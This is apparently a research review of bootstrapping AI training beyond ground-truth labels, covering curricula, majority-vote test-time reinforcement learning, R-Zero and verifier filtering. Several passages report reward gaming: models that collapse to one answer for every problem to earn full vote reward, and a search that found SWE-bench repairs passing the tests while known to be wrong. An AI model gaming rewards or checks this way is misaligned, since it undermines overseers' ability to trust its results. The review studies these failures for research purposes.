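Mazes made it possible to compare voting with a real check, because a path is much easier to check than to find. A program can confirm that every move follows an open connection and that the path ends at the goal. These mazes have no loops, so any such path that never visits the same point twice must be the shortest.

Lee and colleagues tried checking only the moves, only the endpoint, or both. Checking the moves mattered far more than checking the endpoint, which makes sense because a path can go through a wall and still end in the right place. More surprisingly, voting among three copies of the model worked about as well as the verifier, although it used no information about the maze's rules.

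That is encouraging for tasks without a verifier, but the result probably depends on the kind of mistakes the copies make. A path can go wrong at many points, so two failed copies will often disagree. In a task with a tempting wrong answer, such as a question built around a common misconception, the copies could all agree on the wrong answer, which a verifier would still reject. Voting also required training three networks instead of one.

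### How big should the next step be?

Lee and colleagues use "safe range" to mean the difficulties at which the network's labels are still good enough to train on. In reverse addition and copying, they raised the length by one each round and counted how many further lengths the network could already handle with over 99% accuracy. That number grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

This suggests a faster schedule. Because each round adds one digit, more rounds means longer numbers, so the safe range grows roughly in proportion to the length already reached. Suppose, for illustration, that the network can always handle numbers 10% longer than those it was trained on. If each round uses that whole range, getting from 16 digits to 100 takes 20 rounds instead of 84. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that on one synthetic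 task the solvable length can double at each stage.

In multiplication, the normal schedule needs six rounds to get from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6, seven more to reach 7-by-7, and so on. That adds up to 40 rounds for 10-by-10, or 41 if the initial training counts as a round, which is the number Lee and colleagues report. When they added several new combinations of lengths per round, the model reached 10-by-10 in 19 rounds with perfect test accuracy.

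However, they chose the steps by checking accuracy on a test set with known answers. They acknowledge that this usually isn't possible in practice, and it certainly isn't when the goal is to supervise problems that nobody can solve. The faster schedules therefore show how much time one could save by knowing the safe range perfectly. The slower schedules don't have this problem because they raised the difficulty by a fixed amount each round.

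A practical version would need a proxy for accuracy. An obvious candidate is how often separate copies agree, since agreement drops sharply when a step is too large, but shared mistakes would inflate it. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of proxy open.

Pretraining also widens the safe range. On reverse addition, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters could solve problems further beyond its training than one with 1 billion, and both improved faster than the small network under the accelerated schedule. The Llama models had presumably seen a lot of arithmetic in pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining would help on a kind of problem they hadn't seen.

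### When the first step fails

Lee and colleagues name two conditions that are hard to meet outside toy tasks. First, difficulty must be measurable, and most questions in mathematics or ordinary language have no equivalent of counting digits. Second, from the start, the model must generalize slightly beyond its training. Without written intermediate steps, their network couldn't do this for multiplication, so the loop never started.

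A later experiment shows how easily that second condition can fail. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, repeated the ordinary addition experiment with a network of about the same size. They gave it ground-truth labels for sums of 3 to 7 digits and made sure it was also accurate at 8. They then added one digit per round and used the same length filter. The network learned 9-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the next 15. From 10 digits on, most of its labels were wrong but had the right length, so the filter kept them.

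Lee and colleagues had reached 70 digits with this method. Their network started with sums of up to 10 digits and eight times as many labelled examples, and it trained on larger batches. Any of these could explain the difference. The sums that two similar networks learned to solve differed in length by more than 60 digits, and it would have been hard to predict which network would succeed without testing them on longer sums with known answers.

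### Building labels from solved parts

One way around this is to get the labels from something more reliable than the model's direct answer. Zhang and Parkes did this for addition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), two years before Lee and colleagues. They taught a pretrained language model with 582 million parameters two ways to handle sums of up to 6 digits. It could answer immediately or take one step of the method children learn at school. For 141 + 123, that step adds the last digits to get 4 and leaves 14 + 12 as a smaller problem.

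After this training, the school method worked almost perfectly on 7-digit sums, but the model's immediate answers were still poor. Zhang and Parkes therefore used the school method to label longer sums and trained the model to give those answers immediately. The improved model could then finish longer sums after a few steps of the school method, and these answers became the labels for the next length.

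The model checked each label in two ways. It attempted the sum five times, shortening it by one to five digits before guessing the rest, and took the most common answer. It then solved the same sum with the two numbers swapped, and kept the label only if the two answers matched. The model taught itself 22 further lengths, up to 28 digits, before accumulated errors stopped it. By the end, it could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 52% at 32 digits and to zero from 35 digits.

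This is closer to iterated amplification than to Lee and colleagues' loop, because the teacher is the model plus a procedure that makes it more accurate. Shin and colleagues generalized the idea. They split a hard problem into parts the model can already solve, have it solve each one, and combine the results into a label for the whole problem. To label 1133 + 2244, for example, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins 33 and 77 into 3377.

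Such a label can be wrong because the model got a part wrong, or because the rule for joining them doesn't apply. Shin and colleagues prove that the two error rates limit the total:

label error ≤ part error + rule error

Part error is the chance that at least one part is wrong, and rule error is the chance that the label would be wrong even if every part were right. Labels built this way are more accurate than direct answers whenever the right-hand side is smaller than the model's error rate on the same whole problems.

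Both kinds of error caused problems in the experiments. Joining sums fails when a carry crosses from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 give 33 and 105, which join as 33105 instead of 3405. Without a filter, about 61% of the first round's labels were wrong for this reason, and average accuracy on 8- to 23-digit sums ended at 33.5%. When a filter removed every problem with such a carry, average accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network could still do sums with carries in those places, probably because it had learned to carry elsewhere in the number. In the direct comparison with the length filter, the older method stalled at 9 digits, while the new one reached 23 digits in eight rounds.

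When a model labels a problem made of several parts, its errors on the parts add up. In a task where the network had to find a route through a row of connected rooms, one starting model mislabelled about 21% of single rooms. If errors in different rooms are independent, about 38% of two-room labels (1 − 0.79²) should be wrong, and Shin and colleagues measured almost exactly that. After 12 rounds, this model's accuracy averaged 19.4% on rows of 2 to 13 rooms, while a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9%.

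A filter can also leave gaps that don't show up in average accuracy. In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. The labels came from joining two shorter strings and taking the longer of their two runs, and a filter removed cases where a run continued across the join. The remaining labels could all be right, but no remaining string had a run longer than those in the original short strings. The network scored 97.6% overall but almost zero on strings where a run across the join was three digits longer than any run in either half.

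Lee and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so the team built a test with chains of up to 20. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on reverse addition but fell to 80% on ordinary addition when a carry ran across the whole number.

### From toy tasks to language models

Shin and colleagues also tested their method on more realistic problems. In one experiment, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters had to turn English descriptions into sequences of Unix text-processing commands. It first learned 119 single commands from correct examples. It then trained for three rounds on sequences of two, three and four commands, using labels it had made by writing each command separately and joining them.

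The final model got 83 to 94% of sequences right, depending on length, including sequences of five and six commands that it had never trained on. A model that labelled whole sequences directly never got more than 11% right. In the first round, 91% of the joined labels were correct, compared with 8% of the direct ones.

The direct method started unusually badly, though, because the initial model wrote only one command about 70% of the time when asked for several. Many of its labels therefore failed for a superficial reason. A few correct examples of two-command sequences might have made the comparison much closer.

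The other experiment used questions that require several facts, such as "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first had to identify George III and then find the year he died. The dataset's creators had built each question by linking single-fact questions, so the steps were already available. In the first round, 65% of a 9-billion-parameter model's labels were correct when it followed those steps, compared with 53% when it answered directly. After three rounds, the model that followed the steps scored 17 points higher than the directly trained model.

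But if the model can solve the parts, it could also solve them separately whenever someone asks a question. Shin and colleagues compared this approach with training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Initial model, whole problem | Initial model, in parts | Trained model, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0.0 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Routes, 2–13 rooms | 0.0 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
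| Command sequences, 2–6 commands | 5.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Two-fact questions (9B model) | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| Four-fact questions (9B model) | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

For routes, commands and two-fact questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained model did when it solved each problem in parts. Training mostly taught the model to do in one go what it could already do step by step. This is useful because nobody has to split up the problem anymore, but it isn't a new ability in the sense that matters most for supervision. Addition is the clearest exception, because the network learned to handle carries that the joining rule gets wrong. Four-fact questions are a smaller exception.

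Labels of this kind can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and receives a reward for correct final answers. On a task with five string operations in a row, a small network never found a correct answer by trial and error, so it received no rewards to learn from. After brief training on composed labels, 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning brought it to 19% accuracy. The rewards still came from known answers, so this method extends the use of ground truth but doesn't replace it. *h1* (2025), which also relies on known answers, links grade-school mathematics problems into longer and longer chains. Training on these chains raised accuracy on harder benchmarks by a factor of up to 2.06.

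*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) stays closer to the original loop but measures difficulty by the model's uncertainty instead of a digit count. A language model starts with correct labels for easy problems and labels the rest itself. Problems it is fairly certain about go into training first, and the improved model relabels the uncertain ones in a later round. The risk is that a problem the model is confidently wrong about looks easy, so its wrong label enters the training data early.

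### When the model also writes the questions

In all of these experiments, the questions came from a program or an existing dataset. Lee and colleagues list this as another limitation, because a model that has to generate its own harder problems needs some criterion for which problems are suitable.

When a model trains on its own answers, those answers can become less accurate as training continues. In R-Zero, a system for language models, one model writes questions and another learns to solve them, and the two train against each other. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels, the generated answers it trains on, fell from 79% to 63% over training. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds as the model that wrote the questions got stronger.

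Some of these questions have no correct answer. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds, and the share it judged invalid grew over the rounds. R-Zero's filter made this worse. It keeps questions on which 30 to 80% of the solver's answers agree, to select moderately difficult problems. But a badly posed question also produces scattered answers, so its agreement rate can easily fall within that range.

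To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers took 1,273 training questions, 507 of them invalid, and made a second version of the set in which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones while keeping their subject and approximate difficulty. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each version, and the comparison suggested that invalid questions were one cause of R-Zero's decline. Better filtering of answers could not have solved this, because those questions had no right answer.

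## Can a language model's majority vote replace the missing labels?

A majority vote can replace ground-truth labels for a while, mostly in mathematics and with models that already get many of the problems right. Some runs have come close to the results of training on correct answers. But the vote rewards agreement instead of correctness, so a model that trains on it for long enough can learn to give the same answer repeatedly without solving the problem.

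### How a vote becomes a reward

The method needs only problems, not answers.

1. Take a batch of problems and have the model attempt each one many times, typically 16 to 64. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. Use the most common final answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
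4. Adjust the model so that the rewarded attempts become more likely, and move on to the next batch.

Apart from the source of the labels, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers call it test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the same unlabelled questions it will later be scored on.

When Lee and colleagues had separately trained networks vote on multiplication, the vote only decided which answers to keep. Here, all the voters are samples from one model, so they share its systematic errors, and each update changes all of them at once. The most common answer also wins however few attempts agree on it. Suppose 12 of 32 attempts give the right answer, 14 give the same wrong answer, and the other six are scattered. The wrong attempts that agree are rewarded, and the correct ones are not. After the update, the wrong answer is likely to win the next vote by more.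 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) calls this "false-popular mode collapse".

### A quick rise, then a collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics. Each update used 16 problems with 32 attempts at each. They trained the model separately on three problem sets and compared it with a copy they rewarded for correct answers. The test problems came from other rounds of AMC and AIME, two American school competitions.

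Voting matched the best test accuracy achieved with ground-truth labels on MATH, which has 12,000 training problems, and on a set of 919 older AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, voting reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with ground truth. At their peaks, all three voting runs had roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy.

The DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then got much worse, while the ground-truth run kept improving. Each update used 16 problems, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed, but only when training continued for more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 updates.

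It is unclear how much mathematics a model learns from training on majority votes. Liao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on votes for only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, rose from 32.7% to 65.5%. Training on votes for the MATH-500 problems brought it to 73.0%. The model can't have learned that much mathematics from 30 problems, so training probably helped it use what it already knew, for instance by finishing its solutions and stating the answer in the expected form.

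### Why one answer to everything earns full marks

The average reward on a problem is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If 20 of 32 attempts agree, the average is 0.625, whether the 20 are right or wrong. A model can reach the maximum average of 1 by solving every problem reliably or by giving the same final answer to every problem. The second option is much easier on hard problems.

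Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen. When test accuracy collapsed, the reward suddenly jumped and the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's. They became essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer every time. The training included a small penalty for diverging from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

A collapsed model is also unlikely to recover. The size of each adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is from the average for that problem. If all 32 attempts agree, every reward equals the average, and the vote no longer changes the model.

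Unanimity does less harm on a small set of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model settled on an answer to nearly every problem and then stopped changing, with its accuracy still high. They suspect that a constant supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every problem, because it can't settle on an answer to each one separately.

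Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this in another model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes in place of correct answers. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 updates, and by update 846 it gave 0 as the final answer to every question. One of the two attempts they print is for a problem about a sucrose solution, where the correct answer was 68.4 grams. The model's reasoning contained that figure, but its final answer was still 0. It received full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0. So the model could still solve at least some problems, but its final answers no longer depended on that ability.

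### What delays the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 labelled problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same point, so a small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop. But stopping early only preserves what the model has gained, and it requires labels for some problems that resemble the training set.

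Another remedy is to fix the labels in advance. The original model votes once on every problem, and these pseudo-labels stay the same throughout training. The model then can't earn more reward by making its votes more uniform. This made training much more stable and worked about as well as updating the votes continually. However, the improved model no longer supplies better labels, which is the loop's main attraction for bootstrapping. A developer could update the labels occasionally, but Shafayat and colleagues didn't test how often this would be safe.

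An experiment by Rahman and colleagues also suggests that models can learn from fixed labels that contain many errors. They replaced up to 70% of the ground-truth labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. Qwen may be unusually tolerant of wrong labels, since earlier studies found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well for it as correct ones.

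Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by the untrained model's accuracy, which requires ground-truth labels, or by the share of attempts that agreed on an answer, which doesn't. Both versions avoided the collapse through three passes, or about 1,090 updates, roughly twice as many as training on the full set took to reach its peak. Their test accuracy was comparable to that of training on all of DAPO with ground-truth labels.

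This is encouraging for a single round of training, since the model can find suitable problems without labels. But removing the hard problems is a drawback in a scheme of rising difficulty, because the model has to learn those problems next.

A model's training before the voting starts matters too. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen model improved lastingly with majority votes. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, made substantial progress only after it had trained on written-out reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. Training on the solutions without the reasoning didn't help in the same way. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only when combined with training on the reasoning. The researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so this preparation relied on known correct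 answers.

### More votes don't correct a wrong majority

A vote can go wrong in two ways. The model may usually prefer the right answer but happen to produce an unlucky sample, or its most common answer may really be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed these cases separately for problems with two possible answers. If *p* is the chance that one attempt is correct and *m* is the number of attempts, the chance that the vote differs from the model's true preference is at most

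exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²)

Taking more samples therefore makes the vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the pseudo-label more likely to be wrong too. The following table shows the approximate chance that the vote is right.

| Attempts | Each attempt right 55% of the time | Each attempt right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
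| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 33 | 72% | 28% |
| 301 | 96% | 4% |

When a problem has many possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes the vote more likely to select it.

Wang and colleagues observed this in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2025. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with each other rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. That drop was small, since the model had solved only 0.8% of these problems before training. More worryingly, its accuracy on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions fell from 39.5% before training to 10.9% after it.

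Those were bad cases, though. Wang and colleagues ran plain majority voting with five models on six benchmarks and recorded accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. In 23 of the 30 combinations, the model finished above its starting point. It finished lower in four and collapsed before the end in three. All five models improved on MATH-500, by 5 to 17 points.

Attempts to make the vote more robust have had limited success. Co-Reward, which looks for agreement across different versions of the same question, did better than plain voting in only two of the 30 combinations. Wang and colleagues' own method updates the model more cautiously when a vote is close. It also stores unanimous answers and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. This kept the small Qwen model at 45.3% on the multiple-choice questions, but the same two models that collapsed on AIME 2025 under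 plain voting still collapsed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to detect a wrong majority that looks decisive without outside supervision.

Wrong majorities also become much more common as problems get harder, as Liao and colleagues found on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. They report that voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. As a remedy, they propose checking attempts by running code, which brings in an outside checker.

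In a curriculum of rising difficulty, the labels therefore get worse just as the model moves beyond the problems with known answers. Agreement among the model's answers can't be used to detect this, because training on votes raises agreement whether the model is improving or collapsing.

### How wrong votes can still give useful updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a good explanation of why training on majority votes can work even when many of the votes are wrong. Each update adds up the adjustments from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect even on its own problem. It matters mainly if it pushes the model in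 the same direction as many other wrong labels.

To make this precise, they compare the update from majority votes with the one that ground-truth labels would have produced from the same attempts. The difference is the vote's error. Any part of the error along the ground-truth update only makes the step longer or shorter, provided it doesn't cancel the step. The part at right angles to it changes the direction. The condition for that part to vanish involves two averages:

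- *ρ*ₑ measures how closely these sideways errors line up from one problem to another. It is 0 if they share no direction and 1 if they all point the same way.
- *ρ*₉ measures the same thing for the ground-truth adjustments.

If *ρ*ₑ is 0 and the batch has many more than 1/*ρ*₉ problems, the sideways errors cancel out, however many majorities are wrong. The ground-truth adjustments must also have some shared direction, so *ρ*₉ has to be above 0. If *ρ*ₑ is above 0, the total sideways error in a large batch, relative to the ground-truth update, approaches

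*ε* × (*s*ₑ / *s*₉) × √(*ρ*ₑ / *ρ*₉)

Here *ε* is the share of problems where the majority vote is wrong, *s*ₑ is the typical size of one problem's sideways error, and *s*₉ is the typical size of its ground-truth adjustment. Larger batches can't remove this error.

Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by corrupting Qwen3-1.7B's rewards in different ways. In the table, a direction score of 1 means the expected update points the same way as the update with ground truth, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in partly opposite directions. Estimates can be slightly above 1.

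| Source of the errors | Share of rewards that are wrong | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips that depend on the length of the attempt | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips that depend on the length of the attempt | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random flips left the direction intact, while the same number of systematic flips largely destroyed it. Majority votes behaved like the random flips, and the result held at the start of training for five models from the Qwen and Llama families.

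The error rate in the last row is low because a wrong label can still give most attempts the correct reward. If a wrong answer wins with only five of 16 votes and the other 11 attempts give various other wrong answers, the five winning attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other 11 correctly get nothing.

Training on majority votes for some problems can correct a wrong majority on others. Before this training, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 updates on votes for a different set of problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

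Votes are not equivalent to ground truth over a whole run, however. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a single attempt on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with ground truth. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with ground truth. Majority accuracy matters more for bootstrapping, because the majority supplies the labels for the next round. Training on votes made the model much better at giving its usual answer on the first try but did much less to improve that answer.

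Wilson and colleagues' account is also compatible with the later collapse. A model that drifts towards answering 0 everywhere makes the same mistake on every problem, which is a clear case of shared errors. Their condition can therefore hold early in training and fail later. They expect it to fail when the same misconceptions affect many problems, or when a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate.

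Their training runs were too short to show when this happens. They made twenty updates with 256 problems each, 5,120 in total, which is fewer than the 6,400 or more that Shafayat and colleagues' model trained on before it peaked on DAPO. The errors from successive updates were already adding up slightly faster than independent errors would. Batch size may also matter. In Wilson and colleagues' main model, 1/*ρ*₉ was about 50 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per update. Errors could still average out over many small updates, but nobody has tested whether larger batches would delay the collapse.

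The two papers disagree more directly about fixed labels, which come from the original model's votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that these worked about as well as continually updated votes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced far less of the update that ground-truth labels would give. These findings could both be true, because the first concerns complete training runs and the second concerns individual updates. Fixed labels may teach the model less at each step but let it train longer without collapsing.

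### R-Zero: voting on questions the model wrote itself

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with a curriculum that needs no existing problems. Two copies of the same language model take different roles: the Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them. The Challenger earns a reward for questions near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver trains on majority votes among its own answers. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find harder questions.

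The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds, according to VentureBeat. Voting caused only part of the fall, because some of the questions had no valid answer. But the design makes the problem worse by rewarding the Challenger for questions at the limit of the Solver's ability. The Solver's attempts disagree on those questions, so a majority vote is least reliable on them.

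The Solver still improved, but most of the gain came early. The project page for *R-Zero* gives these average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests, in percent.

| Solver | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained Challenger | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| After round 1 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| After round 2 | 34.9 | 38.5 |
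| After round 3 | 34.6 | 38.7 |

The smaller model gained 7.2 points in the first round and only 0.4 in the next two combined. The larger one gained 3.4 and then 0.8. For both models, an untrained Challenger, not adapted to the Solver's level, was enough to produce about half or more of the first round's gain. The slowdown fits the decline in label accuracy, but that doesn't prove bad labels caused it, since the easiest gains may have come first.

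A later system, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples. It also selects medium-difficulty problems from both the generated questions and a human-written pool.

Label accuracy can rise even as the problems get harder, as it did through all three rounds of *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. The model kept relabelling a fixed pool of existing questions, so it could correct its earlier mistakes as it improved. R-Zero's Solver, by contrast, faced a new and harder set of questions in each round.

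## What does a checker add, and when does it pay to move from easy to hard?

A checker, or verifier, can reject a wrong answer even when most of the model's attempts agree on it. This allows training on problems the model rarely solves, where a majority vote is usually wrong. Moving from easy to hard problems then tends to help if the steps are moderate, each round has enough questions, and the model can already solve a fair share of them. In experiments, though, training in strict stages has usually done worse than including some problems of every difficulty in each round.

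### Training on answers that pass

Verifier filtering is the usual loop of labelling, filtering and training, with a verifier as the filter. The model answers questions, usually with written reasoning, and trains only on the answers that pass.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to reason in writing. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they had ten worked examples and 9,741 questions with known answers but no reasoning. GPT-J attempted every question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained a fresh copy of the original model on it, and repeated the process. GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

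The loop stalls once the model solves no new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained on that reasoning as if the model had produced it without the hint. Their filter checked only final answers, so bad reasoning could pass. With five choices per question, a fifth of random guesses would be correct.

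ReST-EM, a 2023 method, uses much the same loop. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tests it on competition mathematics, running the loop only on problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 50.4% on those levels but went from 14.9% to 14.5% on levels 4 and 5. Filtering answers to easy problems didn't help with hard ones, so hard problems have to be added to the loop at some point.

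That is difficult here because both methods compare the model's answers with an answer key, and for hard problems the key consists of the ground-truth labels that bootstrapping is supposed to do without. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human influence attached to each task, such as an answer key, from human judgment built into an evaluator that can score new tasks. Bootstrapping needs either such an evaluator or a task whose rules let a computer check the answer.

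### Why a verifier can work where the model rarely succeeds

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. You can confirm a factorization by multiplying the factors, and the program in Lee and colleagues' maze experiment could confirm a path by following it. A computer can also test code by running it or check a formal proof line by line. An *exact verifier* makes such checks by fixed rules, so it works equally well whether the model solves half the problems or one in a thousand.

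A *learned verifier* is a model that judges answers, either because it trained on examples of good and bad work or because someone prompted it to. It can handle tasks with no fixed rules, but it makes mistakes, and accepting wrong answers does more damage as problems get harder. Suppose the model answers a share *p* of problems correctly, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

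*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies. On MATH-500, one rule-based verifier with an answer key rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table shows how many accepted answers would be correct if these rates stayed the same at every difficulty. The middle column is for a hypothetical verifier that matches the rule-based one except that it accepts 1% of wrong answers.

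| Problems the model solves | Rule-based verifier | Same, but accepts 1% of wrong answers | Language model as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| 10% | 100% | 91% | 22% |
| 1% | 100% | 48% | 2% |

When a model solves only 1% of the problems, even a very good verifier accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones. To be useful at that solve rate, a verifier has to accept almost no wrong answers. It can still be useful if it rejects some correct ones, because that mainly reduces the amount of training data.

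Exact verifiers come closest to this, but they can check the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a program searched for ways to fool the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If someone translated the problem badly into that statement, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

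### How a better model gets more training data

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed verifier filtering mathematically, assuming a verifier that never makes a mistake. In each round, the model answers *n* questions once each and trains on the accepted answers. If *p*(*q*) is the chance of drawing question *q* and *π*(*a*|*q*) is the chance that the model gives answer *a*, then a correct pair appears in the training data with probability

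*p*(*q*) *π*(*a*|*q*) / *Z*

and a wrong pair never appears. *Z* is the *acceptance rate*, the share of all answers that pass. This is the *filtered distribution*, and it favours easy questions. Suppose half the questions are ones the model gets right 90% of the time and the other half are ones it gets right 10% of the time. The acceptance rate is 50%, but nine in ten accepted answers are to the easy questions. If the model gets up to 16 attempts at each question and the researchers keep the first correct one, the hard questions' share rises from 10% to about 45%.

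With unlimited data, a single round would teach the model to give only correct answers to every question it had any chance of solving. In practice one round isn't enough, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of accepted answers. A better model gets more answers accepted, so it has more to learn from in the next round and improves further.

They turn this into a formula. If the model's accuracy at the start of a round is *x*, then with high probability its accuracy afterwards is at least

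*F*(*x*) = 1 − *γ* − *C* / (*c* √*n* √(*x* − *k*/√*n*))

Here *c* and *γ* describe how evenly the model's ability is spread. On all but a share *γ* of the questions, its chance of success is at least *c* times its average accuracy. *C* is larger when training has more possible models to choose from, and both *C* and *k* rise with the confidence required. Applying *F* repeatedly gives a guaranteed minimum after several rounds.

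For example, if *F*(*x*) = 0.95 − 0.2/√(*x* − 0.02), with numbers chosen only for illustration, a model that starts at 10% is guaranteed at least 24% after one round, then 53%, 67% and 70%, with a ceiling of about 71%. A model that starts at 5% gets too few answers accepted, so the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. A model that starts at 80% is guaranteed only 72%. It won't necessarily get worse, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will improve.

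In this example, the guarantee therefore rises from round to round only if the model starts between about 7% and 71%. Using four times as many questions per round would widen that range to between about 2% and 84%. The real constants are hard to measure for a language model, so the theory is more useful for predicting trends than percentages.

### What happened in the experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained a small Llama model to find the length of the shortest path through a graph. Its starting accuracy on the problem sets they chose ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy drifted down on the easiest sets and became unstable on the hardest, where it sometimes collapsed. On the sets in between, accuracy rose, but the gains slowed after two rounds and it levelled off well below 100%.

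They then trained six models for three rounds on two sets of mathematics problems. One was GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. The other was made up of the easiest questions from nine types in DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of school-level exercises. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | Easy exercises, before | Easy exercises, after |
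|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 6.1 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.4 | 13.6 | 55.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 18.1 | 20.2 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 27.5 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

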